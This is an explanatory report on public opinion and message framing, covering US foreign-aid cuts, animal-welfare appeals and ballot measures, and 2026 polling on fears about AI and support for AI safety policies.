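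In early February 2025, 58% of Americans opposed abolishing USAID, according to *Foreign Aid 2025* (Program for Public Consultation, University of Maryland, 2025). However, 60% of Republicans, the voters the administration most needed to keep, were in favour. After most of USAID's programmes had ended, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 45% of Americans opposed the decision to end them and 35% supported it.

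Republicans had already become less likely to accept the self-interested argument. In 2016, 68% of them believed that spending on health in developing countries helps protect Americans from infectious diseases. By February 2025, KFF found that only 49% did, and only 24% thought that closing USAID would make the United States less safe.

Pew Research Center's *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration* (2026) reports that the government paid out $47.3 billion in foreign aid in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about $26 billion less than the year before. In the first nine months of the next fiscal year, it paid out just under $7 billion, or 0.09% of estimated federal spending. In the Maryland survey, 89% of Americans had said the country should spend at least 1%.

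The national-interest defence failed to protect the aid budget, but this was a poor test of whether it persuades people. Defenders made the moral case at the same time, and the administration acted by executive order despite majority opposition. A purely moral campaign might have done no better. One weakness specific to the national-interest argument is that opponents can argue that cutting aid serves the national interest. The White House said the aid bureaucracy was "not aligned with American interests". In its later health strategy, it promised to "make America safer, stronger, and more prosperous" while planning to cut billions more, according to KFF (2026).

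Polls since the closure show opinion moving in different directions. KFF found that the share of Americans who want their country to play a leading or major role in improving health in developing countries fell from 50% in February 2025 to 45% in April 2026, the lowest since it first asked in 2016. Democrats accounted for much of the fall. But the campaign group ONE, in *Survey Finds Rising Support for Global Disease Funding in 2026* (2026), reported that support for funding disease prevention abroad rose from 65% to 72% in about a year. ONE's question mentioned the risk of outbreaks reaching the United States, while KFF's was about other people's health. Support may be holding up better when the question appeals to self-interest, but ONE also asked about funding, while KFF asked about the country's role.

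In June 2026 pollsters for the Rockefeller Foundation showed 2,022 voters a series of facts and arguments about aid. The share who viewed aid favourably rose from 54% to 63% after information about its cost and results, then to 70% after a set of messages. More than three-quarters found the security argument convincing, about the same share as for stories of what particular projects had achieved. Republicans liked the security argument best of the general messages. The survey had no comparison group and mostly presented material that favoured aid, so it doesn't show which message changed minds or whether the change lasted.

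### Who gets the aid?

The reason for giving aid also affects who should get it. Mouser cites an estimate that one charity's vitamin A programme saves a life for about $3,500. A duty to rescue strangers strongly supports funding the programme, but the disease-control argument doesn't, because a vitamin deficiency can't spread to Australia or the United States. Both arguments support funding a laboratory that detects Ebola.

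The public doesn't seem eager to make aid more selfish. In Pew's 2025 survey, 83% of Americans supported giving developing countries medicine and 78% food and clothing, but only 39% supported aid to their militaries. In the Rockefeller survey, only 18% wanted aid always to depend on trade benefits for the United States. But people do consider their country's interests. *How Do People Evaluate Foreign Aid To ‘Nasty’ Regimes?* (2018) describes an experiment in which respondents strongly disliked giving aid to governments that rig elections or abuse human rights, but also valued what their own country got in return.

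Even a public with generous motives can redirect aid. Australians who read about China wanted aid to do more for people in developing countries, but they also wanted more of it to go to the Pacific. That region is thinly populated, and most of the world's poorest people live in Africa and South Asia. Officials may redirect aid more than the public would. Wood and colleagues note that Australia created a new lending scheme for the Pacific partly in response to China.

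Suppose a government spends $10 billion on aid, all of it in the poorest countries. A national-interest campaign raises the budget by 10%, but ministers then move a fifth of the money to countries that matter more for security. The poorest countries now receive

0.8 × $11 billion = $8.8 billion,

which is $1.2 billion less than before. They gain from the campaign only if less than one-eleventh of the new budget, about 9%, goes elsewhere. Wood and Hoy could not show that the national-interest article persuaded more people than the altruistic one, so even a small diversion of money could cost the poorest countries more than the choice of frame gains them. The risk is lowest for projects such as outbreak detection, where the self-interested and moral arguments support spending the money in the same places.

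## How does framing affect support for animal welfare?

Farmed animals can't vote, donate or lobby, so everyone who campaigns for them acts on someone else's behalf. Supporters also have to give something up. People who stop eating meat notice it at every meal, and a law against cages raises the price of eggs, whereas few taxpayers notice the cost of foreign aid. Aid can also help protect taxpayers from epidemics, but shoppers get no comparable benefit when hens have more room.

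Campaigners can appeal to people's self-interest, but most of the arguments that do so are about meat, not how farmers treat animals. Eating a lot of bacon and steak is linked to cancer and heart disease, and crowded sheds can spread germs that make people ill. The environmental argument also appeals partly to self-interest, because climate change endangers everyone. The health argument gives people a reason to eat less meat, but no reason to care whether pigs have enough space.

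### Do appeals to eat less meat work?

A 2021 meta-analysis by Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare*, combined the results of 100 studies with 24,817 participants, according to Faunalytics' *Do Appeals To Animal Welfare Reduce Meat Consumption?*. On average, people who saw an appeal were about 1.22 times as likely as a comparison group to eat little meat or intend to. If half of the comparison group ate little meat, about 61% of the people who saw an appeal would.

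Most of the studies relied on people's own reports of their diet or plans, usually collected soon after the appeal. Mathur's team saw no sign that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished, and the best-designed studies gave similar results. The team still called the finding preliminary and asked for longer studies that measured behaviour directly.

Mathur then worked with Seth Ariel Green and Benny Smith on a stricter review, *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025). It included only rigorous randomised trials that measured consumption. The 41 trials tested health and environmental appeals as well as animal welfare ones, and on average the appeals reduced consumption by 0.07 standard deviations. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who had received an appeal would eat less meat than a randomly chosen person who hadn't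 about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if appeals had no effect.

On that scale, the 2021 average would be a little under 0.3, about four times as large. The two reviews covered different appeals, which may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably reflects the difference between what people say and what they eat.

It isn't clear which appeal works best. In a draft of the 2025 review, appeals to health and the environment were the most reliable, and appeals to animal welfare generally had no meaningful effect. A later version concluded more cautiously that no message, theory or method of delivery had enough evidence to support it. A separate overview of earlier reviews found that 10 of 11 estimates pointed to people eating less meat after learning about its environmental impact, but this count doesn't show the size of the effects.

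Some readers objected to the word "unsolved", because an effect of 0.07 was too large to be due to chance and a cheap leaflet with a tiny effect could still be worth printing. Green replied that the review's claim was only that nobody had good evidence of a way to achieve *meaningful* reductions, not that nothing works. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praised the review's open data but criticised its methods. He thought the team had excluded small studies unnecessarily, guessed too often when working out effect sizes, and hadn't seriously assessed how biased each study might be. These criticisms make the figure less certain, but they don't show that the effect is larger.

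### Could a successful appeal kill more animals?

Campaigns against only red and processed meat had an average effect of 0.25, more than three times that of campaigns against all animal products, according to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy*. But people who give up beef to protect their hearts may eat chicken or fish instead, as in the example MacAskill used to argue against self-interested appeals.

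Suppose that a beef steer yields 220 kg of meat and a chicken yields 2 kg, which is roughly right for American farms. Someone who replaces 22 kg of beef a year with chicken then eats

22 ÷ 220 = 0.1 fewer cattle, and 22 ÷ 2 = 11 more chickens.

This diet kills about 10.9 more animals a year. Most people would replace only some of the beef with chicken, and the rest with beans, cheese or nothing. But the number of animals killed still increases if chicken replaces more than about 0.9% (2 ÷ 220) of the beef.

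Counting deaths gives a chicken and a steer equal weight, which not everyone accepts. A steer also lives longer, about 18 months compared with six weeks for a chicken. But the 11 chickens spend a total of 66 weeks on farms, while a tenth of a steer's life is about eight weeks. Someone who thinks the switch reduces harm would have to believe that one steer's suffering matters more than that of 110 chickens.

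A climate campaigner could count the same switch from beef to chicken as a success, because beef causes several times the emissions of chicken per kilogram. Appeals to animal suffering can have the same problem. A film about cattle may also lead people to eat chicken instead, so the safest appeals are about chickens or about all meat.

### The slaughterhouse poll

People may want governments to protect animals even if they won't change their own diets. In October 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American think tank, asked 1,094 US adults whether they agreed with statements including "I support a ban on slaughterhouses." Of those with an opinion, 47.4% agreed (Anthis, 2017, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*). Before the survey, the institute had recorded a prediction of between 15% and 42%. Including people with no opinion, support was about 43%.

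The result was hard to believe, since only about 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian. In the same survey, 97.5% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do. Even so, some campaigners took the poll as a reason to make bolder demands. Two later rounds of the survey found similar support (45% and 49%).

Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes a 2018 study in which Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray, at Oklahoma State University, repeated the question and also found 47% support. They then asked those who agreed whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, and that people couldn't eat meat without them. 27.1% said they had not, and excluding them lowered measured support to 34%. The true share who had misunderstood was probably higher, because it is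 embarrassing to admit that you didn't understand something you have just agreed with.

Norwood and another colleague, Britton, tested a different wording in 2019. Some people saw the original statement, and others saw "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat." In a rough count of about 1,500 responses, 26% agreed with the first and 18% with the second. The researchers found no convincing evidence for their suspicion that the original survey had raised support by first asking about discomfort with the treatment of animals.

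In 2022 Rethink Priorities presented the slaughterhouse ban as a proposal in Congress and explained what a slaughterhouse is. Respondents then read supporters' argument that killing animals is wrong and can't be humane, and opponents' argument that people have a right to eat meat and that existing practices are humane. In a survey of 700 Americans that July, 20.4% supported the ban, compared with 7.9% of those who also had to explain their answer. That difference is uncertain, because the weighted estimates had wide margins of error and the unweighted gap was only 5 points. In another survey of 2,698 people, who all had to give reasons, 15.7% supported the ban and 67.7% opposed it.

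These results depend on which arguments people are given, as well as on the explanation. The argument for the ban was that all killing for meat is wrong, which most meat-eaters reject. The Sentience Institute had also tried a balanced question, which argued that ending animal farming would reduce harm to humans and animals. In 2021 the average answer was 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly towards a ban. So explaining both sides doesn't always remove support, although that question also offered plant-based and cultured foods in place of meat.

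The simplest explanation is that many people who agreed with the original statement were objecting to cruelty rather than meat. Other surveys fit this explanation, as does Rethink Priorities' test of moderate and controversial descriptions. In a poll of 1,049 Americans, 71% to 85% disapproved of common practices such as battery cages, according to Sentient's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices*. Support for banning factory farming altogether was lower, at 45% in the United States and 56% in the United Kingdom, according to Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US*.

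### What have people voted for?

Voters have decided on both kinds of proposal, and the results have varied widely.

| Place and year | Proposal | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban the tightest cages and crates, and the sale of products from them | 78% |
| California, 2018 | Set minimum space for hens, pigs and calves, including for products from other states | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | Ban factory farming nationwide | 37% |
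| Sioux Falls, South Dakota, 2022 | Ban new slaughterhouses in the city | 48% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Ban large animal farms | 15% |
| Berkeley, California, 2024 | Ban factory farms | 60% |
| Denver, 2026 | Ban the sale of foie gras made by force-feeding | 67% |
| Washington, D.C., 2026 | Ban the production and sale of foie gras made by force-feeding | 73% |

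The Massachusetts and California laws left people free to eat eggs, pork and veal, though at a higher price. California voters approved their state's law even though many of them were buying eggs from caged hens. Economists call this the vote-buy gap. One possible reason is the free-rider problem, which a law solves by making every shopper pay. Some voters may also have expected that the law wouldn't affect their own shopping. In the Sentience Institute's 2017 survey, 75% of those with an opinion said the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals.

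Both laws also combined a moral appeal with an appeal to self-interest. Their official texts gave their purpose as preventing cruelty, and added that extreme confinement threatens consumers' health and can "increase the risk of foodborne illness". We can't tell from the votes which reason persuaded people. A food-safety argument doesn't always favour animals. During bird flu outbreaks, the British government has ordered farmers to keep free-range hens indoors.

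The measures that failed in 2024 would have closed local businesses. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Denver's ban would have shut an employee-owned lamb slaughterhouse and eliminated 160 jobs. In Sonoma County, where agriculture is a major industry, the measure would have closed 21 farms, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Lessons from a New Wave of Pro-Animal Ballot Initiatives*. Berkeley voters approved much the same ban on the same day, but Berkeley had no factory farms to close. Berkeley is also very liberal, so the 45-point gap between the two votes doesn't measure the effect of local jobs alone.

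None of these local votes closely matches the slaughterhouse polls. More than a third of Denver voters supported the ban, about twice the share in Rethink Priorities' larger survey, but closing one plant wouldn't have stopped anyone from buying lamb. In Sioux Falls, the campaigners mainly didn't want a slaughterhouse nearby and didn't object to one outside the city. Their self-interested appeal won 48% of the vote, but the measure would only have moved the killing elsewhere. The nearest thing to a vote on ending meat production was an Oregon petition to ban livestock farming, hunting, fishing and animal research, which didn't get enough valid signatures to reach the November 2026 ballot (Shumway, 2026, *Oregon's IP 28 won't be on November ballots*).

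Pro-Animal Future, the group behind the Denver slaughterhouse measure, changed its approach after losing in 2024. One of its campaigners told Westword that opponents had won by talking about jobs, and that the best strategy was to target particular practices. In 2026 the group targeted foie gras, the fattened liver of ducks and geese force-fed through a tube. Fewer than 20 Denver restaurants served it, according to Focal News' *Denver Voters Back Foie Gras Ban by 36 Points* (2026).

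Voters in Denver and Washington, DC, approved foie gras bans in November 2026, with 67.4% and 73.2% in favour respectively, according to figures from the Humane League, an advocacy group, cited by Roth (2026) in *DC and Denver Voters Ban Foie Gras*. Both campaigns appealed to the animals' suffering. Denver's used pictures of force-fed birds, and Washington's made a four-year-old duck called Olivia its mascot. An organiser quoted by Rathke (2026) in *Initiatives Still Work, just not Always* said that Olivia helped people connect foie gras production with the individual animals it affects. Faunalytics also recommends giving an animal a name and a face to persuade people to eat less meat. But Rathke suspects that many voters had never tasted foie gras, so they had little to lose from a ban, however the campaigns framed it.

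The Washington result was well above the 61% support that the group had found in its polling when choosing campaigns, according to a memo by Aidan, a campaigner at the group. The campaign may have persuaded people, or undecided voters may have leaned towards the ban. Either way, a poll about a specific ban that would barely inconvenience voters predicted the result much better than the polls about slaughterhouses did.

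Popular measures may help few animals. The foie gras bans affect a luxury that most people never buy, while a law on hens' cages can affect millions of birds. The memo acknowledged this and said the main aim for 2026 was to make the organisation more powerful. Pro-Animal Colorado, its Denver branch, now plans to support candidates in the city's election in April 2027. Faunalytics' experiment on American voters, *Political Animals?*, gives it some reason for hope, because liberals, moderates and conservatives all favoured candidates who proposed stronger rules for farmed animals.

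## How worried is the public about AI risk?

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans seemed to believe that AI put them personally in danger. Campaigners on AI risk can therefore appeal to their listeners' own safety, unlike campaigners for hen welfare or for the poor abroad.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Soon afterwards, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American companies to slow AI development together.

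In an online survey for Politico from 13 to 15 September, the London pollster Public First asked 2,064 American adults how great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, as Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

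CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)).

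In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust these leaders may still think the warnings are sincere, because a warning about one's own product sounds more like an admission than a sales pitch.

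### How the question changes the answer

Polls from 2026 give very different impressions of how many Americans fear that AI will wipe out humanity. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters and found the lowest figure below (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens online.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
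|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

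Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked about concern, but Quinnipiac's figure is 28 points higher. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to be concerned about than AI that "will cause the end" of the human race, as YouGov put it. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding these people raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 55% and Quinnipiac's to 74%. That narrows the gap to 19 points, so unsure respondents account for less than a third of it. The September warnings may account for some of the rest.

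The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because people may answer based on how likely an outcome is or how bad it would be. A homeowner may be very concerned about fire without expecting one. The Argument's figure is so much lower partly because its question is about likelihood. A question about "risk" falls somewhere in between, since someone could reasonably call a 10% chance of extinction a moderate risk but not a likely outcome. Many of the respondents behind the Politico headline probably don't expect AI to destroy humanity.

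Questions about likelihood have their own problems. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 67% of a world war and 25% of an alien invasion. The figure for an alien invasion shows that the percentages can't be taken literally. The order is more informative, and AI came seventh of the nine.

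Naming a specific danger can also make people more worried about it. When YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" will end the human race, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% who were concerned about AI. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should be concerned about the broader possibility, though the 4-point difference could be due to chance.

The answer scale also affects how worried the public appears. Fox News (2026) polled voters from 20 to 23 March and found that 66% were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI. Quinnipiac polled adults over almost the same days and found that 38% were "very" concerned and 42% were "somewhat" concerned. The difference between voters and adults is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between 66% and 38%.

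### Why some people reject the danger

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A few days later, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 US adults whether they agreed with the statement, and 59% did. Acquiescence bias may have inflated this figure, because the question used an agree/disagree format.

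Dissenters most often said that other problems deserved more attention. Fewer said that AI couldn't cause extinction, and some of those still expected it to do serious harm in other ways. Disagreeing with the statement therefore doesn't mean thinking that AI is safe. A person can accept that AI might kill everyone and still put healthcare first, much as Americans did in 2024 when Coleman and colleagues asked them to rank extinction against everyday issues.

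Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects of AI in their own lives, and he expects opinion to move quickly once they do. He compares it to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. But he also said that anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

Others doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to take over. In YouGov's spring survey, 54% of Americans thought that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, 27% thought this was unlikely, and 19% weren't sure. The people who think it unlikely have a reason to dismiss stories about AI taking over. If that is why they dismiss them, some may change their minds as AI improves, even without hearing a new argument about extinction.

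### Has concern grown?

Pew Research Center has the longest consistent series. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the latest results, from 3,488 adults in June 2026. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited:

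| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Overall concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. It has been flat since, though concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

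Gallup's surveys with Bentley University recorded more movement. The share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Overall concern in 2026 was therefore close to its 2023 level in both series. But among people aged 18 to 29 in Gallup's surveys, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

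Quinnipiac's figures are higher partly because it doesn't offer a middle answer, whereas more than half of Gallup's respondents said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier Quinnipiac release, reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March. In that poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The figure was 53% in September, so that month's warnings don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives.

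The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed mostly the same people twice, so it can track how individuals' views change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 42% of 1,330 adult citizens expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, and 17% expected a positive one. The interviews ran from 17 February to 20 March. By June and July the figures were 39% and 18%, a change small enough to be due to chance, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months, so people can turn against local data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

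Many people evidently gave noticeably different answers about AI's impact four months apart, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the averages. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

Fear of extinction has probably increased since 2024. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of 1,110 American adults surveyed from 27 November to 3 December 2024 were concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov asked an almost identical question in spring 2026 and found that 45% were concerned, a 9-point rise that is larger than sampling error would normally produce. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey also found more worry about AI by early 2025 than in 2023.

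Throughout 2026, most Americans have thought AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9 to 11 May, 71% said AI was moving too fast. The October figure of 64% is almost the same as Pew's in February, though Pew's respondents could say they weren't sure, and 16% did.

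### Which AI dangers worry people most?

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A campaign that talks only about AI escaping control therefore addresses the less common concern. The more common one still includes some ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as someone using it to engineer a pandemic.

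YouGov's spring survey listed 15 possible effects of AI and showed each person a random ten. The share who were "very concerned" was highest for misleading fake videos and audio, at 63%. It was 57% for a decline in human oversight of decisions, 54% for the loss of privacy, 45% for the replacement of human jobs and 44% for the creation of harmful weapons. It was lowest for the reinforcement of societal biases, at 37%. In a separate question about the end of the human race, 18% were very concerned, about half the share for societal biases.

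Respondents didn't have to choose between the dangers, so these answers can't show how people would weigh them against each other. The answers probably reflect how likely people think each danger is, and most people have seen a fake video. Annenberg's surveys, which didn't include a question about extinction, found the most pessimism about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected AI to have a negative impact. The figure was 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs. Medical research was the clear exception, with 57% expecting AI to help.

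Worry about jobs has grown in every survey series. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's survey, which asked about the next ten years, the figure rose from 73% to 79% in a year.

But people mostly expect AI to harm someone else. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that far more Americans consider generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, very or extremely risky for society than for themselves. Two other polls show the same gap:

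| Poll (United States, 2026) | Society or the country | Themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: generative AI is very or extremely risky | 40% | 23% |
| YouGov: the effects of AI will be negative | 46% | 28% |
| Quinnipiac, March: AI will reduce job opportunities / may make my own job obsolete | 70% | 30% |

The last row compares slightly different things, because the 30% are employed people who were very or somewhat concerned about their own jobs. Even so, the pattern is a problem for messages that appeal to self-interest, because many people who hear a warning about lost jobs will agree with it but assume that other people will lose theirs. That assumption makes no sense for human extinction, but far fewer people are very concerned about extinction.

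### Party, sex, age and income

Concern about AI in general differs between men and women and between the parties, but these gaps are much smaller for concern about extinction. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned in two polls from spring 2026.

| Group | About AI (Quinnipiac) | About AI ending the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 80% | 45% |
| Democrats | 89% | 52% |
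| Independents | 80% | 38% |
| Republicans | 78% | 48% |
| Women | 87% | 46% |
| Men | 73% | 45% |

YouGov interviewed only 300 to 430 people from each political group, so the 4-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could easily be due to chance. The lower figure for independents is more reliable, but it is lower partly because 22% of them weren't sure.

Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and tools, reached a similar conclusion from data collected in October 2025. It asked Americans about 16 concerns and found that political views had no statistically significant effect on how worried they were overall. All the demographic traits together explained only 8% of the variation in worry. Women and spiritual people were slightly more worried.

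By September 2026, liberals had become more worried about AI than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

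Opinion about the pace of AI may also have divided by party. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll reported by Fortune, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. The pollsters and their questions differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and opposed a slowdown, and some of his supporters may have adopted his views.

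The partisan gap is still modest by American standards. In the Politico poll, 60% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. Concern has grown among liberals and held steady among conservatives, so a campaigner would still find many worried people on the right. But the finding from early 2025 that support for reducing AI risk was fairly consistent across parties may be going out of date.

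Age differences depend on the question too. Young adults have become much more negative about AI's effects on society and on jobs. In Pew's June survey, 73% of people under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. But they were no more worried about extinction than anyone else in YouGov's spring survey, where 43% of people under 30 and 44% of people aged 65 and over were concerned. Young adults' views of AI therefore seem to have worsened more because of jobs than because of fears about extinction.

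People's expectations of AI vary more with income than their fear of extinction does. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 52% of people with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, twice the share among those with less than $50,000. In YouGov's survey, 49% of people with family incomes below $50,000 were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 43% of those with $100,000 or more, a difference that could be due to chance.

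People who use AI a lot are more optimistic about it in general, but they may also be more worried that it will cause human extinction. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But in YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Perhaps using AI convinces people that it is powerful, which makes both its benefits and its dangers more believable. Or people who are interested in AI may both use it more and read more about its dangers. Either way, getting more people to use AI won't necessarily make them less afraid of it.

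### Are other countries as worried?

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 34% in the median country. Italy was level with the United States, and South Korea was lowest, at 16%. The United States and South Korea are both rich countries where many people use AI, so the large gap between them means that American results are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

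Pew's question also can't show how many people in each country fear extinction, because people who are relaxed about using AI every day may still worry about catastrophe. In the United States, concern about AI in daily life and fear for human survival follow different patterns by age, sex and party, and they may also vary differently between countries.

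## Which AI policies does the public support, and how far can the polls be trusted?

Worry about AI helps campaigners only if people also want governments to act, and most Americans do. Large majorities support safety rules for AI companies and want development to slow down, but support for stopping it depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

### From safety standards to a ban

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, but "guardrails" could mean almost anything. The question about standards is more informative because it includes a requirement and a drawback, though it doesn't specify who would set the standards or how much they would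 slow companies down.

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC in the same week asked what the government's priorities should be. About 8 in 10 of the 2,140 respondents thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents could have called every goal important, so the gap of about 30 points suggests that they care more about control than about innovation. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about both goals. But people who share the goal of human control may disagree about which laws it requires.

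Mandatory testing is a specific and popular policy. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It found that 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, 89% wanted independent reviews before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, a week earlier, 71% of likely voters supported a bill requiring safety tests before release and 13% opposed it.

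Much of the gap between 89% and 71% may come from people without an opinion. In the institute's survey, 16% said they weren't sure, while Verasight's published results show only support and opposition. Among the institute's respondents who took a side, 85% were supportive (71% of the full sample were in favor and 13% were opposed).

Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of AI development. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. CBS News similarly summarized its September poll as showing that people want to slow development but not stop it.

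Other polls have found majorities for stopping AI development at a certain point. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Nearly three-quarters wanted AI development to be slow and heavily regulated, and just under two-thirds wanted a pause on superhuman AI until it is proven safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years.

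Support for stopping probably did not fall by half in a year when worry about AI was growing. The two polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about all powerful AI systems and let respondents choose to slow development instead of stopping it.

### A ban that gets 63% or 21%

The AI Policy Institute's survey shows how much people's answers depend on the alternative they are offered. The institute is a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, according to Time. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, and says most of its policy questions set each option against its strongest objection.

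Several questions each offered voters two of three policies and made them choose one. The "guardrails" policy would require companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models. The "no regulation" policy would hold only the users of AI responsible for illegal activity. A temporary ban would outlaw systems more powerful than today's until research showed they were safe. Voters also answered similar questions about data centres in their own community.

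| Choice | Share choosing each |
|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| No new data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% to 21% |
| No new data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% to 47% |

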